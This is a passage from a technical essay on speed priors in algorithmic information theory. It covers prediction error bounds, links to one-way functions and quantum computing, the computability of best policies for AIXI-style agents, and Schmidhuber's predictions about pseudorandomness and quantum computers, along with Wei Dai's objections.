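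### What a speed prior gives up compared with M

The same construction produces a world in which M succeeds and S_Kt fails. For any computable approximation to S_Kt, however slow, one can build a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the approximation predicts. A program of fixed length prints this sequence, though very slowly. M therefore makes at most about 1.4 errors per bit of that program and then predicts correctly.

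The domination factor shows how much running time a speed prior can tolerate. If a program p prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps, S_Kt gives them a weight of at least 2^(-|p|)/f(n). The number of errors is then at most about 1.4 × (|p| + log f(n)). For S_Fast, 2|p| replaces |p|. For a 100-bit program and a million predictions, the limits are:

| Steps to print n bits | M | S_Kt | S_Fast |
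|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 139 | 194 | 333 |
| 2^(sqrt n) | 139 | 1,525 | 1,664 |
| 2^n | 139 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

The bounds of Filan and co-authors cover polynomial running times, as in the first row, but the same calculation still gives a useful limit on errors for the second row, because log f(n) is only 1,000 when n is a million. In the last row, log f(n) equals n, so the limit is higher than the number of predictions.

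An exponential domination factor gives no guarantee of good predictions. Filan and colleagues cite the example of the uniform distribution, which assigns probability 2^(-n) to every string of n bits. It dominates every source up to a factor of 2^n, but it always gives the next bit even odds, regardless of the earlier bits.

Under S_Kt, a world that takes too long to compute can become as unpredictable as noise. Suppose the true program takes 4^n steps to print n bits, and no program prints them much faster. Programs that merely copy out the observed bits, like the lookup tables discussed earlier, soon outweigh it, because each new bit divides the true program's weight by 4 and a copying program's weight only by about 2. The copying programs give neither value of the next bit more weight, because there is one for each value.

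### One-way functions and efficient prediction

The construction of a sequence that a fast approximation fails to predict relies on S_Kt having to handle every polynomial running time. Suppose instead that the source takes at most t steps, and that the predictor knows t and may use any number of steps polynomial in t. The predictor can then run longer than the source, so the argument by contradiction no longer works. Whether a fast universal predictor exists in this setting depends on an unsolved problem in cryptography.

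A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to factor the product. Most of cryptography requires one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

If they do exist, so do pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Suppose one stretches a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits in 2^40 steps, and the generator and seed together make a 2,000-bit program. By the bound above, S_Kt would make at most about 2,800 errors on the million bits. An efficient predictor would make about 500,000, since beating chance by a clear margin would distinguish the sequence from coin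 flips. An efficient approximation to S_Kt must therefore fail on sequences like this one, even though they take little computation to produce and nobody designed them to defeat it. For this sequence, S_Fast's "polynomial" running time would include a factor of 2^4,000.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* concludes that secure cryptography rules out efficient extrapolation of all efficiently generated sequences. This is consistent with Vovk's polynomial-time predictor because his first limit lets the machine read only about log n bits of a source's program, which leaves a polynomial number of possibilities to check. A long secret seed exceeds that limit.

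Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, prove the converse, that if there are no one-way functions, a polynomial-time algorithm can carry out a time-limited version of Solomonoff's method. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin had suggested this in 1990 without giving details. The prior in this version is like M, except that the universal machine gets only t coin flips and t steps. Sampling from this prior is easy, because it only requires flipping coins and running the machine. But prediction requires samples that begin with the observed string x, so one has to find coin flips that would make the machine print x. To find them, one has to invert the function that turns coin flips into output, which is feasible if there are no one-way functions.

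The algorithm takes time exponential in the computational depth of the string x, which is its negative log probability in bits under the time-limited prior minus its Kolmogorov complexity. A deep string has a short description but is very unlikely to come out of a quick random computation. Efficient random processes seldom produce deep strings, so slow predictions are rare on data from such processes. The chance that the depth exceeds log t by more than k bits is at most 2^(-k), up to a constant factor.

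Other results since 2020 connect one-way functions to the difficulty of measuring complexity. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) consider the length of the shortest program that prints a string within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the string's length and at least slightly larger than that length. They prove that one-way functions exist exactly when this program length is "mildly hard" to compute on average, which means every efficient algorithm gets it wrong for at least a small, polynomially shrinking fraction of strings. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions also exist exactly when compressing strings to nearly their Kolmogorov complexity is hard on average for some distribution that an efficient program can sample.

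Symmetry of information is the rule that the complexity of a pair of strings is about the complexity of the first plus that of the second given the first. A predictor that learns from short descriptions depends on something like this rule, because it has to divide the information in a long history among successive steps. The rule holds for Kolmogorov complexity up to a small error. With a time limit, it fails if one-way functions exist, a result from the early 1990s that *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) shows that, for programs that may use random bits, one-way functions exist exactly when the rule fails on average.

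*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) proves a stronger guarantee from a stronger assumption. It assumes that an efficient algorithm exists that gives, for every string, a number between its Kolmogorov complexity and its time-limited complexity, up to a small error. A single polynomial-time algorithm can then predict any sequence that a randomised program generates within t steps. For a source with an s-bit description, the algorithm gets within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions, once the sequence has about s/(ε^6 × δ^5) symbols. With s = 1,000 and both tolerances at 0.1, that is 10^14 symbols, ignoring constants, logarithms and symbol length. A second algorithm needs only about s/(ε² × δ) symbols, or a million in the same example, but its running time is t raised to a power that grows as δ shrinks. The assumption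 would rule out one-way functions, so anyone who trusts modern cryptography should expect it to be false.

In the 2025 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of polynomial-time algorithms and prove, without any assumption, that if some efficient method can predict the next bit from a given source to within every fixed error, a member of the family can too. They prove that such prediction is possible exactly when an efficient method can compress the source's output piece by piece to nearly its entropy. As with Vovk's limits, someone has to choose which member of the family to run.

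Some learning tasks don't require predicting the observations. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees a stream of data points and guesses a yes-or-no label for each. An unknown process generates the points within a known polynomial time, and a fixed rule from a known class determines the labels. The learner draws samples from a universal distribution that dominates all such processes, and its share of wrong labels tends to zero. The number of errors depends on the time-bounded complexity of the process and on the richness of the class of rules, and the running time is exponential in that richness. The learner only needs to sample whole histories, whereas sampling only the histories that agree with what it has already seen is hard if one-way functions exist.

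### Quantum algorithms

Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, ask whether a quantum computer could compute a speed prior faster. They simplify S_Fast by counting only programs of the same length n as the string x and stopping after n² phases. They acknowledge they can't guarantee the result is close to the full prior. Each phase then requires counting how many of the 2^n programs print x.

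A classical computer checks the programs one by one, which by one calculation takes on the order of n^4 × 2^n steps. Quantum counting, which builds on Grover's search algorithm, reduces this to n^4 × 2^(n/2). For a 40-bit string, the exponential factor falls from about a trillion to about a million. Both figures are based on running each program for only i steps in phase i. FAST runs an n-bit program for 2^(i-n) steps in phase i, which is far more than polynomial in n by phase n², so the figures hold only for a version with much shorter runs. The square-root saving comes from the number of programs, so it doesn't depend on how long each one runs.

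Catt and Hutter also describe an algorithm that uses repeated sampling to estimate the share of programs that print x. It can take longer than the classical method, although it appears exponentially faster because the number of trials depends on the acceptable error and not on 2^n. The share may be as small as 2^(-n), and measuring it then requires an error at least as small, which raises the time to about n^4 × 2^(2n).

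To get around this, they compute a "quasi-conditional" prior, which gives each program the observed history as part of its input. The program no longer has to produce that history itself, so the probabilities can be large enough for the sampling method to be fast. The new quantity is only conjectured to be close to the speed prior's actual conditional probability, and without that conjecture the speed-up has no known value for prediction.

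Catt and Hutter doubt that quantum computers can provide an exponential speed-up for their simplified prior. They conjecture that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Most researchers believe quantum computers can't do such counting efficiently in general. The argument that rules out a polynomial-time classical program for S_Kt doesn't directly rule out a quantum one, because a sequence built with a fast quantum approximation might take a classical computer more than polynomial time, and the loss bound wouldn't cover such a sequence. If pseudorandom generators that are secure against quantum computers exist, neither speed prior has a fast quantum approximation.

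## Can the best policy under a speed prior be computed?

A program can calculate either speed prior as accurately as desired, though this takes an enormous amount of computation. To choose a policy, the agent must also add up utilities over many possible worlds for every policy and compare the totals. Unlike under M, it can calculate these totals under a speed prior, but comparing them may still be difficult.

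Whether a measure is computable can depend on which resource it counts. *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) defines a family of measures that differ only in the resource counted. The version that counts actions is computable in polynomial time, while the version that counts program length is uncomputable without an oracle.

### Worlds that respond to actions

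S_Fast and S_Kt give weights to strings, and a string doesn't respond to an agent's actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) models a world as a program that reads each of the agent's actions and prints an observation before reading the next. In the Solomonoff version, a world program q has weight 2^(-|q|). Schmidhuber proposes replacing M with a speed prior and calls the resulting agent AIS. He states that its predictions of its own observations converge to the true probabilities if the speed prior dominates the true world. This convergence claim leaves open how to find the best policy.

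Filan and colleagues treat only strings, so the definition below and the results that follow from it are derivations from their work and Hutter's. S_Kt is M with a random time limit, which is at least t with probability 1/t. Now let the coin flips produce a world program, and let the world end when the limit runs out. If the agent takes the actions a, the probability of the observations o is then

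S_Kt(o | a) = the sum of 2^(-|q|) / t(q, a, o) over all programs q that print o when they read a

The running time t now depends on the agent's behaviour, because one action may set off a much longer computation than another.

### Getting within a margin of the best

Suppose the agent acts for a fixed number of rounds, with finitely many actions and observations in each, and has a computable utility function with values between 0 and 1. Then there are only finitely many policies. The agent can run every world program against every policy and stop each run after T steps. No program can read more than T bits in that time, so the agent needs to try at most 2^T sequences of coin flips.

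This leaves out the worlds whose time limits are above T. Their total probability is at most 1/T, so they can't change any policy's expected utility by more than 1/T. The policy with the highest calculated total is therefore within 1/T of the best one. For a margin of 0.01, the agent runs about 2^100 (10^30) coin sequences for 100 steps each, against every policy.

Leike proves a similar result for an agent that faces a known, computable world for infinitely many rounds, provided that later rewards count for less at a computable rate. Beyond some round, the remaining rewards together are worth less than the margin, so the agent can ignore them. The theorem requires probabilities that add up exactly. A semimeasure's probabilities do not, but counting the end of the world as one more possible observation makes them add up.

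### Why the exactly best policy may be out of reach

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains that at least one best policy exists under these conditions. Finding one exactly is harder, because no general procedure can tell whether two computable numbers are equal. Each calculation gives a policy's value only to within a margin of error. If one policy is strictly better than the rest, a precise enough calculation will separate it from them. If the best policies tie, their margins overlap at every level of precision, and the agent can't know whether a more precise calculation would reveal a difference.

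A tie can be a problem even though either choice would do. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors of equal value, apart from a possible bonus. The left door has the bonus if a program p stops and prints 1, and the right door has it if p stops and prints 0. If p stops at step n, the bonus is 2^(-n). Running p for 40 steps therefore gives the value of both doors to within 2^(-40).

A procedure that always picked a best door would have to answer even when p never stops, so it couldn't wait for p to finish. Someone could then write p to run the procedure on this same choice and print whichever bit puts the bonus behind the other door, so the procedure would pick the wrong door. Therefore, no procedure finds an exactly best policy for every computable utility function.

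For one utility function and a finite number of rounds, the best policy is a finite table that some program prints, but it is difficult to know which program. With infinitely many rounds, Leike shows that a program can keep revising its choice of each action until it settles on an exactly best one, but an observer may never know whether it has settled.

### A million branches or 2^1023 policies

An agent with two actions, two possible observations and ten rounds makes its first choice before seeing anything, its second after one of two observations, and its tenth after one of 512 sequences of observations. It has 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 decision points in total. With two choices at each, there are 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308.

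If the world responds only to actions the agent actually takes, the agent doesn't have to compare all these policies. Each round has four outcomes, one for each pair of action and observation, so ten rounds have 4^10 = 1,048,576 complete branches. The agent starts with the last round and finds the better action after each possible history. It then uses those values to do the same for the round before, and continues back to the first choice. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes AIXI's choice as a formula of this kind, which alternates between maximising over actions and summing over observations. The resulting policy is also best under the original prior, for the same reason that the updating agent and the updateless chooser agreed about the lamp.

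Each branch also requires running the world programs. Hutter works out the computation time for a prior that includes only worlds with descriptions of at most l bits and running times of at most t steps. For the ten-round problem, the agent needs on the order of 4^10 × 2^l × t steps per action, or about 10^15 with l = 20 and t = 1,000. Hutter considers such an agent practically useless. In chess it would outplay any program that searches all continuations by brute force in t steps, but such programs play very badly.

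Working backwards still takes time exponential in the number of rounds, and a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Leike cites a proof that, in worlds the agent can only partly observe, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected utility is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

Even this shortcut fails when the world contains a predictor. In Hutter's model the agent and the world have "mutually inaccessible work tapes", so the world's response can depend on what the agent does but not on what it would have done in another branch. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. An agent working backwards from tails would refuse to pay, like an updating agent, and so lose the prize on heads. Because the value of one branch depends on the agent's action in another, the agent has to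 compare whole policies. The margin argument still holds, because it already involves comparing whole policies and each world program can take the policy as an extra input.

The amount of computation the predictors add depends on how much of the policy they examine. If they examine only three of the 1,023 decision points, the agent can try all eight combinations of actions at those points and work backwards for each one, which takes about eight million branches. If they examine every point, there may be no shortcut. For instance, the 1,023 choices could represent true or false values in a world that gives a reward only if those values satisfy some logical formula. Finding the best policy for that world means solving the formula, and nobody knows a method that is fast for all formulas.

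### Hutter's AIXItl

Hutter designed AIXItl as a computable counterpart to AIXI. It searches through programs that choose actions instead of summing over programs that model the world. Each candidate program reads the history so far, proposes an action, and estimates the reward it will collect from then on. Before acting, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the candidates of at most l bits that are proven never to overestimate. In each round it runs these candidates for up to t steps each and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

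This takes on the order of 2^l × t steps per round, or about 10^21 steps with l = 50 and t = 1,000,000. Checking the proofs beforehand takes far more steps, about 10^307 for proofs of 1,000 bits.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any candidate within the limits. This doesn't guarantee the most reward, because a candidate may act well without being able to justify a high estimate in the time allowed. A candidate must also be able to continue plans that other candidates began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

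AIXItl doesn't find the best policy under a speed prior, because its estimates are lower bounds on expected reward under Solomonoff's weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior than the ideal agent AIXItl approximates, though others may do better in particular worlds. The limit t applies only to the agent's own calculation, so a slow world keeps its full weight, and Hutter points out that a proof can account for that world's rewards without running it. AIXItl also drops worlds that contradict what it has observed, so it is an updating agent.

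### Universal solvers

A universal solver applies Levin's search to any problem whose answers it can check, so it takes at most about 2^|A| times as long as any program A that solves the problem. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extend this bound to systems that act partly at random, including agents built on language models. They argue that such an agent should divide its time among many partial attempts, because if it runs each attempt to the end before starting the next, a few extremely long attempts can make the expected time infinite.

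For a 30-bit program that takes one second, the bound is 2^30 seconds, or about 34 years. If experience with earlier problems let the solver describe the same program in 10 bits, the bound would fall to 17 minutes. Achille and Soatto prove that the largest possible speed-up from past data, measured in bits, is the amount of algorithmic information the data share with the solution.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a search for routines that save work on a fixed set of tasks. It tries every routine up to a certain length, running each alongside an exhaustive solver so that every task is eventually solved even if the routine never stops. It then keeps the routine with the lowest total work, including the work of checking answers. This routine can't do worse than the exhaustive solver on those tasks, but it may not help with new ones.

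Both methods minimise the work needed to reach an acceptable answer, whereas the speed-prior optimum maximises expected utility over possible worlds. A universal solver could search for a policy whose expected utility is above a given target, since it can estimate the utility of any policy it finds. But checking that no other policy does much better requires a rough estimate of the best value, and finding that is most of the original problem. Achille and Soatto acknowledge a similar difficulty when a reward has no threshold for success, because the solver cannot detect when it has reached the maximum. They show that an optimal stopping rule exists if the solver can forecast what further search will bring.

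Another algorithm of Hutter's, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, needs no such check. It searches for programs with proofs that they solve a well-defined problem within a certain time. Finding a policy within a fixed margin of the best is a well-defined problem, so HSEARCH could solve it almost as fast as the fastest program with such a proof. Schmidhuber warns that the search for proofs adds a constant delay that may be huge. Here HSEARCH would only speed up the calculation, and the weights would still come from the speed prior.

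### What an agent commits to when it stops early

A policy could do as badly as possible in every world that runs for more than 100 steps and still be within 0.01 of the best, so a margin of 0.01 guarantees very little to an agent in such a world.

An updating agent can recover from this by ruling out the quick worlds that don't fit its observations, then resuming the calculation with a higher T to compare the remaining worlds. An updateless chooser that has already fixed its whole policy can't do this. After observations that only slow worlds produce, it takes whatever action its table happens to contain, because no world in its calculation gave it a reason to prefer one action over another.

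Stopping after T steps thus brings back the fixed time limit that the gradual penalty was meant to avoid. Suppose that in a version of counterfactual mugging, the tails world finishes within T steps and the heads world doesn't. The chooser counts the payment but not the prize, so it commits to refusing even if the prize is large enough to make paying the better policy under the full prior.

The agent could instead commit to a procedure in which it keeps the original weights, continues the calculation when an observation arrives, and acts on the improved totals. It could then take slower worlds into account without conditioning on its observations. But a predictor would have to work out the result of that later calculation to predict the agent. The agent might also calculate for longer after some observations than after others, and its actions might then not together form a good policy.

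## What does the bet on a cheaply computed world predict, and on whose computer?

A speed prior has consequences for physics only if the physical world is one of the outputs it covers, as Schmidhuber supposes. He adopts Konrad Zuse's 1969 thesis that a deterministic computation produces everything that happens, perhaps on a grid of simple cells that each react to their neighbours. Zuse's thesis makes events themselves computable, whereas Solomonoff needed only their probabilities to be computable. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber argues that quantum physics provides no evidence against Zuse's thesis. He then treats the history of the universe as a sample from S_Fast, or from a similar prior for a less efficient way of computing it.

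Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes and "does not worry about computation time". Computation time doesn't matter to the inhabitants either, because they experience only local time and can't tell how many steps of the big computer go into each of their seconds. By 2000 Schmidhuber assumed that the Great Programmer had limited resources, and the predictions below depend on that change.

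### How long will the universe last?

S_Fast gives each phase of FAST half the probability of the phase before, so whichever phase produced our history so far, the chance that the computation continues into the next one is at most 1/2. If the program prints history at a steady rate, doubling the age of the universe takes twice as many steps, or one more phase. Schmidhuber concludes that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(-n) of lasting 2^n times its present age. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so by this bound it has at most a 10% chance of reaching 138 billion years and at most about a 1.4% chance of reaching a trillion. S_Kt penalizes computation time in the same way and gives the same figures.

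The figures change if the rate isn't steady. Suppose the universe takes more steps to compute as it expands, so that the total number of steps grows with the square of its age. Lasting ten times as long then takes a hundred times as many steps, and the chance falls to 1%. Schmidhuber makes an exception for the opposite case, where early states were much harder to compute than later ones. If the first year took 1,000 times as many steps as everything since, another 13.8 billion years would add only 0.1% to the total, and the universe would very probably last that long.

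Schmidhuber admits that nobody can verify this prediction, and waiting provides almost no evidence against it. If the universe survives another thousand years, the odds of a rival theory in which it lasts forever rise by a factor of only about 1.00000007.

### Is apparent randomness pseudo-random?

Physicists treat the moment a neutron decays as truly random. A program that produces a world with true randomness can get the random bits only from its input tape. Under S_Fast, every bit read from the tape lowers a program's weight by a factor of 4. A short, fast pseudorandom generator could supply any number of bits without this reduction in weight. Schmidhuber therefore predicts that some simple and fast generator determines when neutrons decay, even neutrons far apart.

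He expects the same for entangled particles, whose measured spins are correlated over long distances, and suggests that a new look at the data might reveal "nonlocal algorithmic regularity". The word "nonlocal" is needed because experiments that violate Bell's inequality rule out the idea that each particle carries its own predetermined results, provided the experimenters choose their settings independently of the particles. The experiments don't rule out a generator whose output depends on events at both measurement sites, or one that also determines the settings.

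Wei Dai objected to the reasoning in December 2000 on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist. He complained that S_Fast gives a random string of n bits a probability of about 2^(-2n), whereas every earlier candidate prior gave it about 2^(-n). He suspected that the prediction came entirely from this extra penalty. Schmidhuber (2000) replied the next day that even the most general priors give vanishing probability to truly random universes, and that S_Fast only adds the requirement that the generator be fast.

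Dai (2000) replied in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures* by comparing two programs. Program X contains the laws of physics and reads a new bit from its tape whenever something random happens. Program Y contains the same laws but treats the rest of the tape as a pseudorandom generator that supplies those bits. X is a little shorter. Any one random history has a tiny probability, but X can produce a huge number of them. Dai points out that these two factors cancel under a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit.

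Suppose the history contains 1,000 random bits, and that Y together with its generator is 200 bits longer than X. If both take equally long to run, their weights, relative to X before it has read any random bits, are:

| Prior | All histories from X together | Y with its generator |
|---|---|---|
| M or S_Kt | 1 | 2^(-200) |
| S_Fast | 2^(-1,000) | 2^(-400) |

S_Fast favours the pseudorandom world by a factor of 2^600, while the other two priors favour the random one by 2^200. Schmidhuber is right that any single endless random history has probability zero, but so does any single endless series of coin flips, and that is no reason to think the coin is rigged. If one accepts Zuse's thesis, true randomness is impossible, and no prior is needed to exclude it.

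Dai thought the consequence absurd because, if a few hundred bits determine everything that happens, a single tea leaf in theory contains enough information to compute the history of the universe. He wanted each new bit of information to halve the prior probability, as it does under S_Kt, which Filan and colleagues proposed sixteen years later. A prior can therefore penalize computation time without predicting that randomness is fake.

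### Looking for the generator

Finding the generator would be very strong evidence for the prediction. If a short program fitted past decays and then correctly predicted the next 100 bits of decay data, the chance of guessing all 100 correctly would be 2^(-100).

Levin's search is the natural way to look for a generator. It would find one with a Kt value of 70 bits after about 2^70 steps, which would take a supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second about 20 minutes, ignoring overheads. At 100 bits, the same search would take about 40,000 years. A failed search is evidence only against generators with Kt values up to the level it has reached, and Schmidhuber concedes that nobody has an upper limit on how long to continue.

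The records may also be incomplete. The numbers from 1 to 100 follow an obvious pattern, but someone who has only 7, 19, 54 and 57 can't see it. Schmidhuber adds that an overly simple generator might produce a world too simple for observers like us, and that the laws of physics might prevent anyone inside the world from discovering its generator. This last possibility is serious if one-way functions exist, because no efficient test could distinguish a good generator's output from random data, even if the generator were short and fast.

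Schmidhuber therefore calls the prediction verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within any time fixed in advance. He defends believing it anyway by comparing it with gravity: nobody has checked that apples fall on planets in other galaxies, but everyone believes they do, because a theory with separate laws for those apples would be more complicated. The comparison flatters the speed prior, because the theory of gravity has survived many observations that could have contradicted it, while no generator has yet predicted a single decay.

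Schmidhuber also predicts that algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well. This requires nature's generator to be a weak one, not merely pseudorandom. Programmers run most randomised algorithms on ordinary pseudorandom generators, and the algorithms usually work well. If an efficient algorithm worked with coin flips but failed with nature's bits, it could be used to tell the two apart, which would show that the generator was weak.

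### Will large quantum computers work?

Schmidhuber's 2002 paper also predicted that large-scale quantum computation won't work well. A quantum computer with k qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, can be in a combination of all 2^k possible bit strings at once. An ordinary computer can simulate this directly by storing one number for each string and updating these numbers at every operation. That takes about 7 × 10^16 numbers for 56 qubits and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Most experts believe that an ordinary computer needs exponential time for this, though nobody has proved it. If the program that runs our universe has to do this work, each added qubit doubles the number of steps, which adds one bit to the time charge.

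In a later lecture for Serious Science, Schmidhuber makes an exception for machines that simulate quantum systems and for adiabatic computers, which slowly change a physical system until its lowest-energy state encodes the answer. He still expects universal quantum computers that could break cryptographic codes to fail. But in theory an adiabatic computer can do whatever a universal quantum computer can with only a polynomial slowdown, and simulating arbitrary quantum systems is as hard as universal quantum computation. So the exception makes sense only for limited machines that an ordinary program can simulate efficiently.

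Schmidhuber doesn't say how large "large-scale" is, but the time penalty suggests a way to estimate it. The penalty depends on the number of steps needed to compute the whole history, so a quantum computer matters only if computing its part takes a substantial share of those steps. Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of about 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. Multiplying this by the roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter in the observable universe and by the universe's age in seconds gives about 10^121 operations, or about 2^400.

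Small quantum computers don't conflict with the prediction. If our universe's program runs for 2^400 steps, simulating a perfect 56-qubit machine adds a negligible number of steps. A machine of around 400 qubits would double the total, and each extra qubit beyond that would halve the world's weight. If the program runs for only 2^150 steps, the threshold drops to about 150 qubits.

This estimate assumes that the program doesn't already simulate every particle in full quantum detail, which would take far more than 2^400 steps even for a drop of water. If the world takes little computation to run, its program must use shortcuts for ordinary matter, and those shortcuts should eventually give wrong answers for a large quantum computer.

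### What the sampling experiments show

The best-known evidence comes from random circuit sampling. A device runs a randomly chosen sequence of quantum operations on n qubits and returns strings of n bits. A perfect device returns some strings more often than others, in a pattern that is hard to compute. To score a device, experimenters average the probabilities that a perfect device would return each of its strings, then multiply by 2^n. Blind guessing scores 1 on average, and a perfect device scores about 2. According to *Tight Query Lower Bounds for Quantum Sampling* (2026), Google's 2019 experiment scored about 1.002, and there is theoretical evidence that no efficient classical algorithm can score noticeably above 1.

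The excess of 0.002 is small because errors ruin most runs, but with enough samples we can distinguish it from guessing. This is some evidence that quantum computation works as physicists expect. But as *Quantum Advantage* (2026) explains, the ideal probabilities in the score come from simulating the same circuit on a classical computer. If experimenters can check a score completely, a classical computer could also have produced the samples, given enough time. A program running the universe can take as long as it needs, so directly checked experiments can't show that simulating our world takes a lot of computation.

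Experimenters have to extrapolate from smaller circuits to larger ones. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) considers this heuristic, because a circuit's quality may deteriorate faster than expected as it grows. It also warns that the results for small circuits might come from classical simulation instead of a working quantum device. Classical methods keep improving, and *Ideal random quantum circuits pass the LXEB test* (2026) describes the sampling experiments as in a "prolonged battle" with them.

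Factoring would be a better test because the answer can be checked immediately by multiplication, however the machine found it. A quantum computer that factored 2,048-bit numbers would need more than a thousand reliable qubits, each probably made of many physical qubits to allow error correction. Simulating the full quantum state of such a machine on a classical computer would take more than 2^1,000 steps.

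Even this wouldn't be conclusive. By the usual estimate, a classical computer could factor such a number in about 2^112 steps, far fewer than 2^400. A universe's program could therefore include a special routine that detected a factoring machine and supplied the right answer. The routine would lengthen the program, and every new kind of quantum calculation that worked would require another one. It would be strong evidence against Schmidhuber's prediction if many different quantum algorithms gave correct answers, each on well over 400 reliable qubits. If machines kept failing at some size for no reason that engineers could find, that would support it.

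### What certified randomness certifies

Researchers have also used sampling experiments to produce "certified" random numbers, which might seem to contradict the claim that all randomness is pseudo-random. Certification is meant to guard against a supplier of random bits secretly using a pseudorandom generator. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) reports a demonstration on a 56-qubit Quantinuum computer. A client uses a small random seed to generate challenge circuits, sends them over the internet to an untrusted quantum server, and checks the strings that come back. The server has to answer faster than anyone could simulate the circuits classically. A high score therefore suggests that it ran them, in which case quantum mechanics implies that the results are random.

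*Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes such a certificate as proof that the bits came from a random process that "a deterministic algorithm cannot replicate". This holds only under a time limit. The client in this experiment used classical supercomputers to check the scores, and a deterministic algorithm can simulate a 56-qubit circuit and use a pseudorandom generator to choose strings with the right probabilities, but not before the deadline. That deadline applies to the server and not to the program running the universe, so the experiment doesn't refute Schmidhuber.

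Theorists can also prove only a modest amount of randomness. For a related sampling problem, *Tight Query Lower Bounds for Quantum Sampling* cites a 2026 proof that certifies n/40 bits of min-entropy for a whole list of n-bit strings. If n is 1,000, this is 25 bits, so no list has a probability above 2^(-25). The proof covers only an adversary who holds no quantum information connected with the device.

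The analysis behind the certificates assumes that quantum measurement outcomes are random, which Schmidhuber denies. It also requires the client's seed to be random, but if one generator drives the whole universe, it produces both the seed and the server's answers. To count against his claim, an experiment would have to rule out a generator that controls both, and it's hard to see how anyone inside the universe could do that. Even the more limited claim about an untrusted server is in dispute, because *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* argues that someone who can fake a quantum advantage can also fake the certificate.

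### What changes when the machine changes?

All these predictions assume that the computer running our universe takes about as many steps as the reference machine in the definition of S_Fast. For M, changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant because, as Schmidhuber explained in 1997, a fixed compiler program lets one universal machine run another's programs.

A speed prior also charges for the time the compiled program takes. Suppose the computer running the universe, the host, has taken 2^100 steps to produce our history:

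| Time the reference machine needs to imitate t steps of the host | Extra time charge |
|---|---|
| 8t | 3 bits |
| t² | 100 bits |
| 2^t | about 2^100 bits |

Only the penalty in the top row is independent of how long the world runs. Quadratic slowdowns occur even between ordinary Turing machines, and Schmidhuber specifies several work tapes for his reference machine because a one-tape machine can need t² steps for a computation that takes t steps with several tapes. For priors with weights 2^(-|p|)/t^a, a quadratic slowdown has the same effect as doubling a. It also lowers the predicted chance of the universe lasting ten times as long, from 10% to 1%.

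Schmidhuber has an answer for a predictor that updates. If our history comes from a different computer or an inefficient program, it is a sample from some other prior S', but S_Fast dominates S', so the loss bounds still apply. This works if the host is slower than the reference machine or faster by a constant factor, and it nearly works if the host is quadratically faster. If the host computed n bits of history in n² steps, for example, the reference machine would need n⁴. For a million bits, that adds about 40 bits to the time penalty and at most about 55 prediction errors. But if the host is exponentially faster, the factor between the priors is also exponential, and the bounds no longer guarantee anything.

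Observing our own computers wouldn't reveal which kind of machine the host is, because a computed universe can look quite different from the level that runs it. Schmidhuber points out that people inside a computed universe could build a machine that runs FAST and computes further universes, whose inhabitants might know nothing about the level above.

### Dai's self-duplicating computer

Dai raised the problem on 19 December 2000, when he asked in what sense FAST was the most efficient way of computing everything, as Schmidhuber had claimed. He noted that some strings are much faster to compute on a quantum machine than on a classical one, so the prior seems to depend heavily on the model of computation. He then described a computer with an instruction to duplicate itself, so that it can run two programs in parallel, and another to join the copies' outputs. Each copy can duplicate itself again.

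Dai runs an algorithm he calls FASTER on this computer. In phase i, it runs every program of up to 2^i bits for 2^i steps. Phase 3, for example, runs all 510 programs of one to eight bits for eight steps each, which would take an ordinary computer 4,080 steps. Dai's computer splits in two whenever a program reads a new bit, with one copy continuing as if the bit were 0 and the other as if it were 1, so the whole phase takes eight units of time.

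Dai observed that a speed prior based on FASTER satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate too, if one measures time on the new computer, but doesn't imply that randomness is pseudo-random. To see why, consider when a program first finishes. Under FAST it finishes in phase |p| + log t, because the programs have to share the computer's time. Under FASTER they all run at once, so a program that takes t steps finishes in phase log t, however long it is. Halving the probability with each phase then gives it a weight of about

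2^(-|p|) / t

This is its weight under S_Kt, provided the programs themselves use only ordinary instructions. Each random bit now halves the weight, and program X again outweighs program Y. So the second length penalty in S_Fast, and with it the prediction about beta decay, comes from assuming that the host runs its programs one after another.

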